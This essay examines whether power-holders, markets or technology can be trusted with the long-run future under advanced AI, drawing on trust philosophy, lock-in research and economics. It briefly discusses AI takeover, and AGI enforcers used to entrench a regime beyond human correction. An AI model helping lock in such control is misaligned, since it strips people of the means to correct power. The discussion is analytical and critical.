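# Can power, markets and technology be trusted to steer the long-run future under advanced AI?

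## What does it mean to trust power, markets and technology with the future?

Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that can do most of the work people now do, may change who decides the long-run future, the centuries and millennia ahead. Rulers and companies have always made choices with long consequences, but they needed many other people to carry those choices out, and later generations could undo much of what they did. Advanced AI might weaken both limits. A few people could use machines to carry out their choices, and early decisions could lead to lock-in, a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by which values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Whoever held power when the technology arrived would then have unusual influence over the future. If nobody held enough power, competition between firms and states would determine the outcome instead.

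The question is whether people would be right to trust power, markets or technology to bring about a good future, and what would have to be true of them to justify that trust. Steering the future means determining which long-run future comes about. A dictator might do this on purpose, but a market might also do it without anyone intending the result.

### Who or what would do the steering

One option is to trust the people who hold power now, including heads of government, the executives and owners of AI companies, and the officials who command armies and security services. The case for trusting them depends on what they want, how good their judgement is and who can hold them to account.

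Another candidate is markets and technical competition that nobody directs. Techno-capital means markets, investment and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process that sets its own direction. The idea comes from the British philosopher Nick Land. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he imagined the world drawn into what Epoch Magazine describes as a "technocapital singularity". In a later text, Land wrote of this process that "its only purpose is itself". *A Spectre Haunts the Planet* (Dyer-Witheford and Mularoni, 2025) contrasts that text with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's much more optimistic use of the term.

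The remaining candidate is a divided order, in which many states, firms, courts and associations each keep enough power to block, inspect or remove others. A market also has many participants, but competitors can usually only outdo each other, whereas a court or parliament can forbid an action.

Arguments for leaving AI with the people now in charge often treat two different claims as one. The first is that existing institutions should be kept. The second, which partly contradicts it, is that control should be concentrated, so that one person or a small group can decide major questions without the consent of others. In *Liberal distrust*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2002) argues that liberalism began in distrust and that the principal purpose of the American constitution was to restrict government. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, traces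 the same attitude to David Hume, who advised designers of constitutions to assume that every officeholder is a self-interested knave. So a person who wants the United States government, as it stands, to steer the future wants Congress, the courts and the states to have a part in it. Handing the decision to a president alone, or to one company with a president's approval, would discard a good part of that system of government.

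### Trust and reliance

People rely on many things they do not trust. The moral philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), imagines shoppers who keep buying food from the local shop after someone has poisoned goods there. They rely on the new security guards to scare off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful, but they trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him not to want them harmed. Baier's first definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". When someone we merely rely on fails us, we may be disappointed but not let down. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have felt this way if he had slept in one day.

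Trust is also limited in scope. On Baier's analysis, one person trusts another with a particular thing and gives them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions. A government or company that tried to improve the world in ways nobody had entrusted to it would be open to the same criticism, even if it succeeded.

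Markets fit this account badly. Many philosophers hold that we depend on chairs and the weather without trusting them (*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An undirected market process seems more like the weather than like the shopkeeper, because it has no good will to lose. Strictly speaking, then, people can rely on techno-capital but can't trust it. This isn't an argument against markets, since bridges also deserve reliance. But it does mean that a person should look for evidence of which outcomes the process rewards and whether it will keep rewarding them when conditions change, rather than evidence of motives.

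Hardin's account of trust does not require good will. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin (2002) argues that one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue, and so has his own reasons to take her interests into account. He calls this encapsulated interest. The account fits firms that need customers and states that need taxpayers, but it also implies that if the stronger party stops needing the relationship, the reason for trust disappears. Power alone does not provide a reason for trust. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's example of a man holding a gun to someone's head, where trust is irrelevant because the man can be certain that his victim will obey.

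Both accounts have known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's account therefore seems to describe reliability rather than trustworthiness. Critics of Baier point out that people trust strangers without presuming their good will, and that someone with good will may lack the values that the person trusting them cares about.

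Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can trust a government in either sense. Hardin thought most citizens of large societies could not, because they know too little about officials' interests. *Finding Trust in Government*, a paper in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, argues instead that citizens can trust a government without working out what its representatives stand to gain. The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", and on either view a citizen who cannot tell what officials want still has to decide how much to leave to them.

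In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest. This means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter. For example, she would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. She calls the usual aim in public debate, to have more trust, stupid, and cites the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings.

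Popularity and continued use are therefore weak evidence. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observes that people who buy bottled water show that they mistrust the tap, but that where nobody can opt out, what people do reveals little about whom they trust. Nobody can opt out of the long-run future, so when millions of people use a company's AI products, we learn almost nothing about whether they would trust the company with that future.

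### Four conditions of warranted trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified if good evidence supports it, and well-grounded if the trusted person is trustworthy. Trust in a skilled swindler can be justified without being well-grounded, because he leaves convincing evidence. When power over the long-run future is at stake, one would want trust to be both.

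The four conditions below are this report's own summary of ideas from Baier, Hardin and O'Neill, none of whom lists them in this form.

- Aim: the holder of power wants what is good for the people under that power, or has lasting reasons to act as if it did. Where nobody is in charge, the process has to reward such outcomes.
- Competence: the holder can achieve what it aims at, and can judge what would be good in circumstances nobody has met before.
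- Inclusion: the aim covers everyone affected, including those with nothing to offer in return. Exploitation and conspiracy, Baier remarks, thrive on trust just as justice does, so partners can trust each other perfectly well at an outsider's expense. Hardin's mechanism does nothing for people who have no relationship to continue, and people not yet born are the plainest case.
- Correction: others can find out when the holder of power is going wrong, and can stop or replace it. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys socks because it takes them back without questions. It has made itself vulnerable to her, and she counts that as very good evidence.

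Auditing is a familiar test case for trust, because investors cannot check a firm's books and must depend on an outsider. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill reports some flippant answers to the title question. Managers want an auditor who comes promptly, signs anything and goes away, while shareholders want one who is fast and cheap and never misses a fraud, except perhaps a profitable one. Both answers are about the auditor's aim. The second is also about inclusion, because employees, pensioners and lenders can lose heavily from a fraud that benefits shareholders for a while. Outsiders cannot easily judge an auditor's competence directly, so they look at qualifications and track record.

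The auditor does fairly well on correction. Managers know there will be unwelcome consequences if the auditor qualifies the accounts, and after the collapse of the energy company Enron the profession argued at length about its own conflicts of interest. But the auditor also needs checking, and so does whoever checks the auditor. O'Neill thinks every guarantee is incomplete, so at some point people have to trust. Checks can also do harm. She cites schools that teach to the measure and a midwife whose paperwork took longer than delivering the baby. A check is worth having if it improves conduct or gives outsiders usable evidence, and some elaborate systems do neither. Investors who lose money through one bad auditor can hire another, but there may be no second chance with the long-run future.

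Baier's discussion of unequal relationships suggests that trust can coexist with correction, though a critic could object, with some justice, that the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we can claim to trust them. Her example is an old-fashioned husband who leaves the children's upbringing to his wife. He can sensibly go on trusting her while staying vigilant, provided that fear of him is not her only motive. If it is, he would be wise to shrink her discretion to almost nothing, because she could use it to change the balance of power in her favour. Baier does not think such a husband is in the right, and she proposes a moral test. A relationship of trust is corrupt if it depends on threats or concealment, or on anything else in one party that would weaken once that party knew the other was counting on it. She allows exceptions, such as the fear of punishment that deters open crime.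 A company that kept the public's confidence only because the public did not know its plans would fail her test.

### Two standards for a good future

We can ask what a good future would be without settling our disagreements about morality. *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by William MacAskill, written partly with Fin Moorhouse, does not require consequentialism (the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong) or moral realism (the view that there are objective facts about value). Readers who doubt that such facts exist can replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. MacAskill also warns against committing now to any particular picture of the ideal society, because people still have so much to learn.

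This leaves two standards, which can give different verdicts. One is whether a future is better than today, and the other is whether it is close to the best achievable. Many people asked to imagine utopia would describe a society like their own without its worst flaws and with plenty of what they already want, which MacAskill calls a common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a near-best future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a mostly-great future as one with at least 50%. MacAskill suggests that the step from the present to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures.

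The percentages are meant only for cases where value can be measured. MacAskill says he worries that such abstract arguments could lead him astray. He also sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just process, a condition many people would add. The distinction is still useful to someone who distrusts the numbers, because an arrangement that makes nearly everyone richer and healthier meets the modest standard but may prevent something much better.

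### If AI does what its operators intend

The question assumes that AI systems largely do what their operators intend, which may turn out to be false. Alignment research tries to make it true. If that research fails badly enough, AI systems themselves could end up steering the long-run future, whatever people had decided about rulers or markets.

Solving alignment would still leave most of the question open, though. MacAskill separates *S*, the chance that we avoid losing nearly all value this century to extinction or AI takeover, from *F*, the value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would gain (1 − *S*) × *F*, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain *S* × (1 − *F*). With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which he says are close to his own views, the gains are 2% and 72% of the best feasible value,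 a ratio of 36. This ratio depends heavily on his pessimism about *F* and falls to 4 if *F* is 50%. He is also unsure how much anyone can do to raise *F*, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

An obedient AI pursues whatever its operator intends. A head of government or chief executive who uses one can do more, but has the same motives and the same blind spots about whose interests count. Such a leader may even become harder to correct, because human staff sometimes refuse an order or report it, and an obedient AI would do neither.

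## Why might decisions made early in the age of AI last for a very long time?

In the past, people who trusted the wrong ruler usually got another chance, or their children did, because rulers died, armies changed sides and foreign powers invaded. The argument that advanced AI could end this pattern is fairly recent, and for a while even its supporters considered it weak. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He had only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to rely on, not an in-depth technical report.

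Riedel then worked out the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, but they discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build them.

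Finnveden and his co-authors say that lock-in happens at a particular moment if some feature of the long-run future was really uncertain before it and much less uncertain afterwards. They prefer this to asking whether change is almost impossible, because then you have to say for whom, and a dictator, for example, can always change his mind. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats rulers who could give up some control but never do as one of the central cases. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that their definition has a drawback. It puts a society that locked in its first guess and is no longer open to correction in the same category as one that reflected for centuries, settled on a view and would still listen to a new argument.

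### Goals that survive copying

Earlier attempts to bind the future relied on spoken tradition or on texts, and even texts that last can hold only a little information. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An AI system could spend years discussing goals and difficult cases with a founder, and later generations could ask it for a ruling. If scientists learned to emulate whole human brains, emulations of the founders could answer instead.

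Copying need not degrade such a record. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of storing a given bit wrongly. A majority vote of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote of five about 0.001%. Computation can use the same method, with several machines running each step. The total work for a calculation of *w* steps grows only in proportion to *w* log *w*. This assumes that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages every bit at once, so the institution would also have to spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this part of their case solid, and it relies mostly on methods engineers already know.

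### Enforcers that do not age or defect

An institution also needs someone to carry out its goal. Human officials have their own desires, and many governments have fallen because soldiers or police joined a coup or did not resist it. AGI systems that shared the institution's goal could do all of its essential work without aging or changing sides.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might make a constitution last. It could align an AGI with the constitution and design its military and police robots to obey it. It could also store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check whether later versions have departed from it. He compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

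Nobody yet knows how to align an AGI this reliably. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, and so could use slow and expensive alignment methods. The founders might also accept a system that only mostly shared their values if the alternative was a long series of human successors who shared them less.

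The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and software consistently degrades even though it does not die. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman grant that an AGI would have to keep learning and that learning might shift its goals, as it does in people. They propose often resetting most systems to a tested state and having copies that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot.

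Hard cases would go to a fresh copy of the original judge. This is also meant to answer the objection that successors always reinterpret what they inherit. But a copy started in an unfamiliar world would need a briefing, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the verdict. One proposal is to give many copies the facts in different orders and compare their verdicts, which would reduce the arbitrariness but not eliminate it.

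These procedures deal well with some of Hanson's examples. Nations and firms drift partly because new people with different views keep arriving, and resets would prevent a similar drift. But software rots largely because everything around it changes, which resetting a program doesn't prevent. As a last resort, the institution could forbid the inquiries that cause trouble or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological progress altogether. A stagnant society might well last for millions of years on Earth if no rival kept innovating.

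### Succession and outside rivals

When an authoritarian ruler dies, the next one may want something different. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake, while her successor, Elizabeth I, executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing stopped.

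These two findings are compatible. Many dictators lose power through coups and wars, which a cure for ageing would not prevent. But in regimes secure enough for the leader to die in office, his death was the main opportunity for change. AGI could matter more than medicine because it might remove several causes of downfall at once.

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and his co-authors point out that copies of a human mind would each pursue their own happiness and could come into conflict. Such a regime therefore seems unstable. A dictator would do better with an AGI that cared only about the regime's goal.

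Rulers might also choose the values of the next generation. Designers already shape the preferences of AI systems, and MacAskill expects that parents will probably be able to do something similar for their children. A dictatorship could then have a population that sincerely supported it, so it would need little surveillance. MacAskill sees a danger for free societies too. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents and companies could stop it, even without a dictator, by passing on the prevailing norms exactly. People might even fix their own beliefs. A zealot, for example, could make himself permanently certain of his religion.

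Foreign rivals have ended many regimes that their rulers meant to last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire after about a century. Even peaceful countries can weaken a regime elsewhere. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat. MacAskill argues that separate states could also become entrenched if defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way.

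Unknown technology might still upset such an order. Japan had almost entirely suppressed firearms before an American fleet arrived in 1853, and then its government hurried to re-equip. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that inventions change who rules only when the contenders start out fairly equal. They doubt that any invention would let a powerless faction overtake an institution with an unlimited supply of loyal AI workers. Eventually there might also be no major inventions left to make. Their reply is more convincing about weapons than about accidents and weak points. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. They also make an exception for alien civilisations, though they and Hanson both expect it to be around a billion years or more before we meet one.

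### First claims and gradual entrenchment

Space settlement could make an early division of resources permanent. If star systems are far easier to defend than to capture, whoever gets them first can keep them. If the rule were that settlers own whatever they reach first, the groups with the most power when settlement begins would hold nearly everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A more principled procedure might be fairer, but any mistake in it would last just as long.

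MacAskill thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI speeds up technological progress. He estimates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would use only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. The assumption about defence is the doubtful step, since he calls it plausible but does not try to prove it.

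Rulers could gain near-permanent power without planning to. A government that is confident of ten years in power can use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity, and it implies that the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AGI to speed up wars and shifts of power so much that leaders would want unusual stability just to survive their natural lifespans. Once they had that stability, they could probably extend it with little extra effort.

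MacAskill's overall forecast is more moderate than these scenarios suggest. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

### A constant chance of collapse

An order would need a very small annual risk of collapse to be likely to last 10,000 years. Suppose it has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year. Its chance of surviving *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*, and its half-life, the time by which it has a 50% chance of having collapsed, is about 0.69/*p*. At 0.1% a year, the half-life is about 690 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is roughly 1 in 22,000. At 0.0001% a year, the half-life is about 690,000 years, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is 99%. For comparison, Christian Tarsney notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) that the astronomer Martin Rees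 gave humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.69% a year if the rate is constant.

Real risks change over time. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed the lifespans of 324 premodern states across five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed some states to persist for millennia. None of these states had anything like AGI, so the rates at which they ended are weak evidence of how long a future order would last.

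Escape velocity would make the yearly risk of an order ending fall over time. If an order had a 90% chance of surviving each of MacAskill's doubling periods, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, or 10,230 years. If the yearly risk instead stayed the same as in the first decade, the order would have practically no chance of lasting that long. Even with escape velocity, its chance of survival would keep shrinking with each further period, and it could last indefinitely only if the risk per period also fell towards zero fast enough.

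We are also unsure what the yearly risk would be, and using an average can make long survival look much less likely than it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.0001%. The chance of surviving 100,000 years is then about 9%, and practically all of it comes from the more stable case. Using the average risk of about 0.9% would put that chance near zero. A sceptic who thinks lock-in improbable therefore can't dismiss it by pointing to how long governments usually last.

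The model also ends with the government's collapse. But a government's values can outlast it or change while it is still in power, and whatever replaces it may be no better.

### Earlier attempts at permanence

Dynasties have usually depended on heirs, who have often disappointed the founder. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten's religious revolution did not long outlast him. Orders that survived longer tended to change. According to the University of Exeter's account of the research on premodern states, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves" to do it.

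MacAskill notes that the liberal values of the US Constitution have persisted for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form, and he thinks AGI-enforced institutions could preserve them for much longer. But some of the Constitution's best features came from those modifications. The original text tolerated slavery, and an enforcer that faithfully preserved the founders' views might have obstructed abolition. When successors reinterpret a founding text, they make its values less permanent, but they can also correct its mistakes.

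Religions have outlived most states, helped by writing and by interpreters who applied old texts to new circumstances. Destroying an alternative for good seems to have been easier than preserving an orthodoxy, and it needed no advanced technology. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade to eradicate Catharism, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By MacAskill's figures, the campaign killed about 200,000 Cathars, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Catholic Church could not keep its own position secure, and the printing press later helped Protestantism spread.

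In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critic on the academic blog Crooked Timber calls it contentious that history shows early flexibility followed by rigidity. The examples here don't establish that pattern, but they don't refute the case for lock-in either, because AGI might remove most of the things that ended past orders, such as death, disloyalty and invasion.

### Lock-in and the correction condition

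Some entrenchment may be desirable. Many people would welcome permanent basic human rights, or a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that could change only in ways people endorse, such as through democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill has called this the lock-in paradox, because some institutions may have to be fixed to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Even so, in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that removing the risk of value lock-in altogether would be "even better" than steering it towards open-minded values.

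Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition could cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. This is a serious problem for the liberal proposal. If an AGI decides what counts as a fair vote, and people can vote on everything except that AGI, they have lost an important means of correction. But if they can change every rule by an ordinary vote, they can also vote in a dictatorship. The usual compromise in constitutions is to make some changes harder than others, and an AI-enforced order would probably have to do the same.

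The importance of the correction condition therefore depends partly on whether lock-in is feasible. If it isn't, a bad choice of whom to trust could still lead to many deaths, but later generations could undo some of the harm. If it is, people need a working way to remove a ruler before they hand over power, because a ruler with loyal enforcers can refuse to create one later. Leaving aside alien civilisations, Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they regard a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. Even a reader who finds these estimates far too high has reason to insist on correction, because an order with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year is as likely as not to last more than twenty generations.

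## What is the case for letting markets and technology set the course?

Most routes to lock-in start with a ruler or an institution that has a goal and can enforce it. One way to avoid them would be to put nobody in charge and let investors, inventors and customers determine the future. Many people in the technology industry expect this to work better than any plan. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us". Current Affairs' *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023) calls Andreessen's essay more a religious catechism than a manifesto. Many of its sentences do begin "We believe", but it also contains arguments that an economist would recognise.

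### The optimistic case

No single writer sets out the whole case. Put together from several of them, it has six premises:

1. Millions of people each hold a little of the knowledge of what to make and how to make it, and prices bring that knowledge together better than any planner could.
2. Competition makes sellers serve buyers whatever their motives, and buyers keep most of the value that inventions create.
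3. Since about 1800, markets and technology have made ordinary people far richer than any earlier arrangement did.
4. Advanced AI will continue the pattern, because technology that raises productivity also raises wages.
5. Markets correct mistakes, because many firms try different things and those that fail their customers close.
6. Nobody can choose the course anyway. Competition will produce the same technologies whatever governments do, so attempts to steer only delay the benefits.

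The conclusion is that people should let markets and technology set the course, and speed them up where they can.

The claim about prices comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that planners can't know everyone's preferences and all the available means, because much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. If they did know, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. Hayek says that a planner would therefore have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot" (quoted in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek’s The Use of Knowledge in Society*). That man doesn't know what is happening in the rest of the economy, but he learns about it through prices. Hayek's example is tin (recounted in a summary also called *The Use of Knowledge in Society*). If someone finds a valuable new use for tin, its price rises and other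 users economise. They need to know that tin has become scarcer, but not why.

Andreessen also argues that markets don't depend on good motives, quoting Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest rather than his benevolence. A seller who disappoints buyers has to change or leave the market, while a monopoly or a ministry can carry on as before. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. If that is right, even greedy inventors mostly benefit other people.

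The growth record is the easiest part of the case to defend. The manifesto opens with the writer Marian Tupy's observation that someone born in Sumer in 4000 BC would have found the technology of Norman England quite familiar. Living standards began to climb steeply in the eighteenth century, and life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1800. Even some critics accept most of this. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* starts with what the manifesto gets right, then argues that technology has become so powerful that straightforward optimism is out of date.

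### Accelerationists and Nick Land

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants faster technological progress and fewer restrictions on AI. Its founding notes, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), extend Hayek's argument. They argue that regulators work with simple models of an economy that is chaotic and only partly visible to them. Even total surveillance wouldn't be enough, the notes say, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models that people can understand. The notes also argue that central control tends to make firms and societies more alike, and that suppressing variety slows adaptation. They infer this from a theorem in biology, by which average fitness rises faster in a more varied population.

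This warning is reasonable when applied to human regulators but less convincing for an AI planner, which would not be limited to models that people understand. So advanced AI might weaken Hayek's case against planning, although such a planner would raise all the problems of concentrated control.

The notes then propose, much more boldly, that life and intelligence arose because physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy. They describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that captures energy on a larger scale. Accelerationists aim to follow this "will of the universe". One reader replied beneath the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The reply is fair, because even if physics makes an outcome likely, we still have to ask whether we want it.

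The notes also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some in the movement call themselves post-humanists. This position is far from Andreessen's promise of jobs and cheap goods, and fairly close to that of Nick Land, whom both texts credit. Land expects much the same process that they describe, but he does not claim that it serves humans. In "Meltdown" he predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

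People can agree about where techno-capital is going and disagree about whether to welcome it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* traces the dispute over e/acc to whether one believes in "the inherently aligning behavior of markets". Land's position shows that this belief needs its own argument, because a process can reinforce itself without benefiting the people caught up in it.

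### What the first welfare theorem proves

Economics has a theorem that looks like the missing argument. Economists call an allocation of goods Pareto efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that:

- no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices;
- there is a market for everything people care about, including goods delivered at future dates;
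- what one person makes or consumes affects others only through prices, which rules out pollution and unpriced risks;
- people know what they are buying, and always want a little more of something.

The proof is short, at least for an economy where people only trade existing goods. Suppose some other allocation would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Anna's new bundle must cost more than she has, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they have, or they could have bought it and used the change to end up better off. In total, the new allocation costs more than all the goods in the economy are worth, so there aren't enough goods to provide it.

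Several of the assumptions hold less well under advanced AI. A few companies may be large enough to set prices. A developer that runs a small risk of a worldwide disaster would suffer hardly any of the harm if it happened. People not yet born can't trade with anyone. Economists have remedies for some of these failures, such as competition law, taxes and liability for damage, but somebody with power has to apply them.

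Even if every assumption held, an efficient outcome could still be bad. Suppose one person owns everything and wants to keep it all. That allocation is efficient, because feeding anyone else would leave the owner slightly worse off.

If utility is logarithmic, so that doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, a market weights each person's interests by their share of total wealth. A person's utility is then the sum, over all goods, of *a* ln *x*, where *x* is the amount of a good she consumes and *a* is how much she likes it, with her *a*'s adding up to one. If her share of total wealth is *w*, she spends *aw* on each good, and at price *p* she gets *x* = *aw*/*p*. One more unit would add *a*/*x* to her utility, which equals *p*/*w*. Multiplying this by *w* gives *p*, which is the same for everyone, so moving goods from one person to another can't raise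 the wealth-weighted sum of utilities.

So if we weight each person's utility by her share of wealth and add up the results, moving a little of any good from one person to another cannot raise the total. Since extra consumption adds less and less utility, a big transfer can't raise it either. The competitive equilibrium therefore maximises this weighted sum.

If one person owns 99% of the wealth and ninety-nine others share the remaining 1% equally, the owner's wellbeing has 9,801 times the weight of each other person's (0.99 against 0.01/99). Dividing the wealth equally would cut the owner's consumption to one ninety-ninth of what it was and multiply everyone else's by ninety-nine. With logarithmic utility, each of the ninety-nine would gain as much wellbeing as the owner lost. The market doesn't bring about this gain because its weights cancel out the greater value of a pound to someone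 poor.

The example assumes the economy's size is fixed, which defenders of markets will rightly question. Equal division would weaken the incentive to work and invest, and ninety-nine poor people might do better with a small share of a fast-growing economy. But this is a claim about how growth spreads, and the theorem can't support it.

Growth wouldn't help those who have nothing to spend, because their interests have no weight in a market. They include future people, animals, and digital minds, if some AI systems turn out to have experiences but cannot own property. Andreessen cites the economist Nicholas Stern's idea that markets are how we take care of people we don't know. This is true of strangers with money, but the others count only as far as someone with money cares about them, as parents do when they save for their children and vegetarians do when they stop buying meat.

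A government can change the weights by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Under stronger assumptions, the second welfare theorem shows that a society could reach any efficient outcome this way. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects vulnerable people, and the theory partly supports him. But whoever decides how to redistribute wealth then determines much of the outcome.

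### British wages and the machines

According to Andreessen, 300 years of history prove that technology drives wages up. British history only partly supports this. Allen (2009) reports in *Engels’ pause* that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by 12%. Most people who started work in 1780 were dead by 1840. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so the growth did eventually reach workers.

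Owners did much better in the meantime. Allen estimates that capital's share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth. This is compatible with Nordhaus's 2%, which measures what innovators keep from their own innovations. Innovators can keep very little while the owners of factories and machines, as a group, gain a great deal.

Optimists can take more encouragement from Allen's explanation than from his numbers. New machinery raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so profits rose. Capitalists saved and invested those profits until there was enough capital for the new technology, and from then on wages kept up with productivity. In his model, wages recover without anyone steering the process.

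In their book *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give politics a much larger part. The economist Paul Seabright (2024) describes the book as a broadside against the belief that technology is taking us relentlessly towards a better world. They argue that a technology's effects depend on the social and institutional setting in which people adopt it. The review *D. Acemoglu and S. Johnson, Power and Progress* likens technology, in the view they reject, to a car with a locked steering wheel, where society controls only the accelerator and the brake. Their main example of better steering is the period after the Second World War. As Publishers Weekly's *Power and Progress* summarises it, strong unions, regulation and relatively enlightened managers made sure that automation raised workers' productivity and created skilled jobs.

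Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation can raise average output per worker without raising marginal productivity, the extra output from hiring one more worker, which sets wages in a competitive market. If a factory replaces a hundred workers with machines and keeps one person to watch them, its output per worker rises sharply, but hiring another worker would add almost nothing. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries, and that wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't push for their share. Cotton became one of Britain's largest industries, yet cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. The economist David Ricardo, whom Andreessen lists among the patron saints of techno-optimism, at first believed that machinery would help workers, but Acemoglu and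 Johnson think the textile industry probably changed his mind.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this evidence. He recalculates the rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as about 39%, and points out that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives a wage rise of 18%. Gregory Clark estimates that wages rose by 46.5% over the same period, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their wage data, and Allen finds Clark's unconvincing.

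Crafts's more important objection is that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate how income was divided. Workers' standard of living depends on the prices of what they buy, such as food, but labour's share of national income depends on the prices of what the economy produces, and British manufactures were becoming cheaper. After correcting for this, Crafts finds that labour's share changed little. Profits rose from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners. He also notes that real wages rose by almost 12% between 1770 and 1820, even though population growth that fast would have cut them by about a quarter in earlier times.

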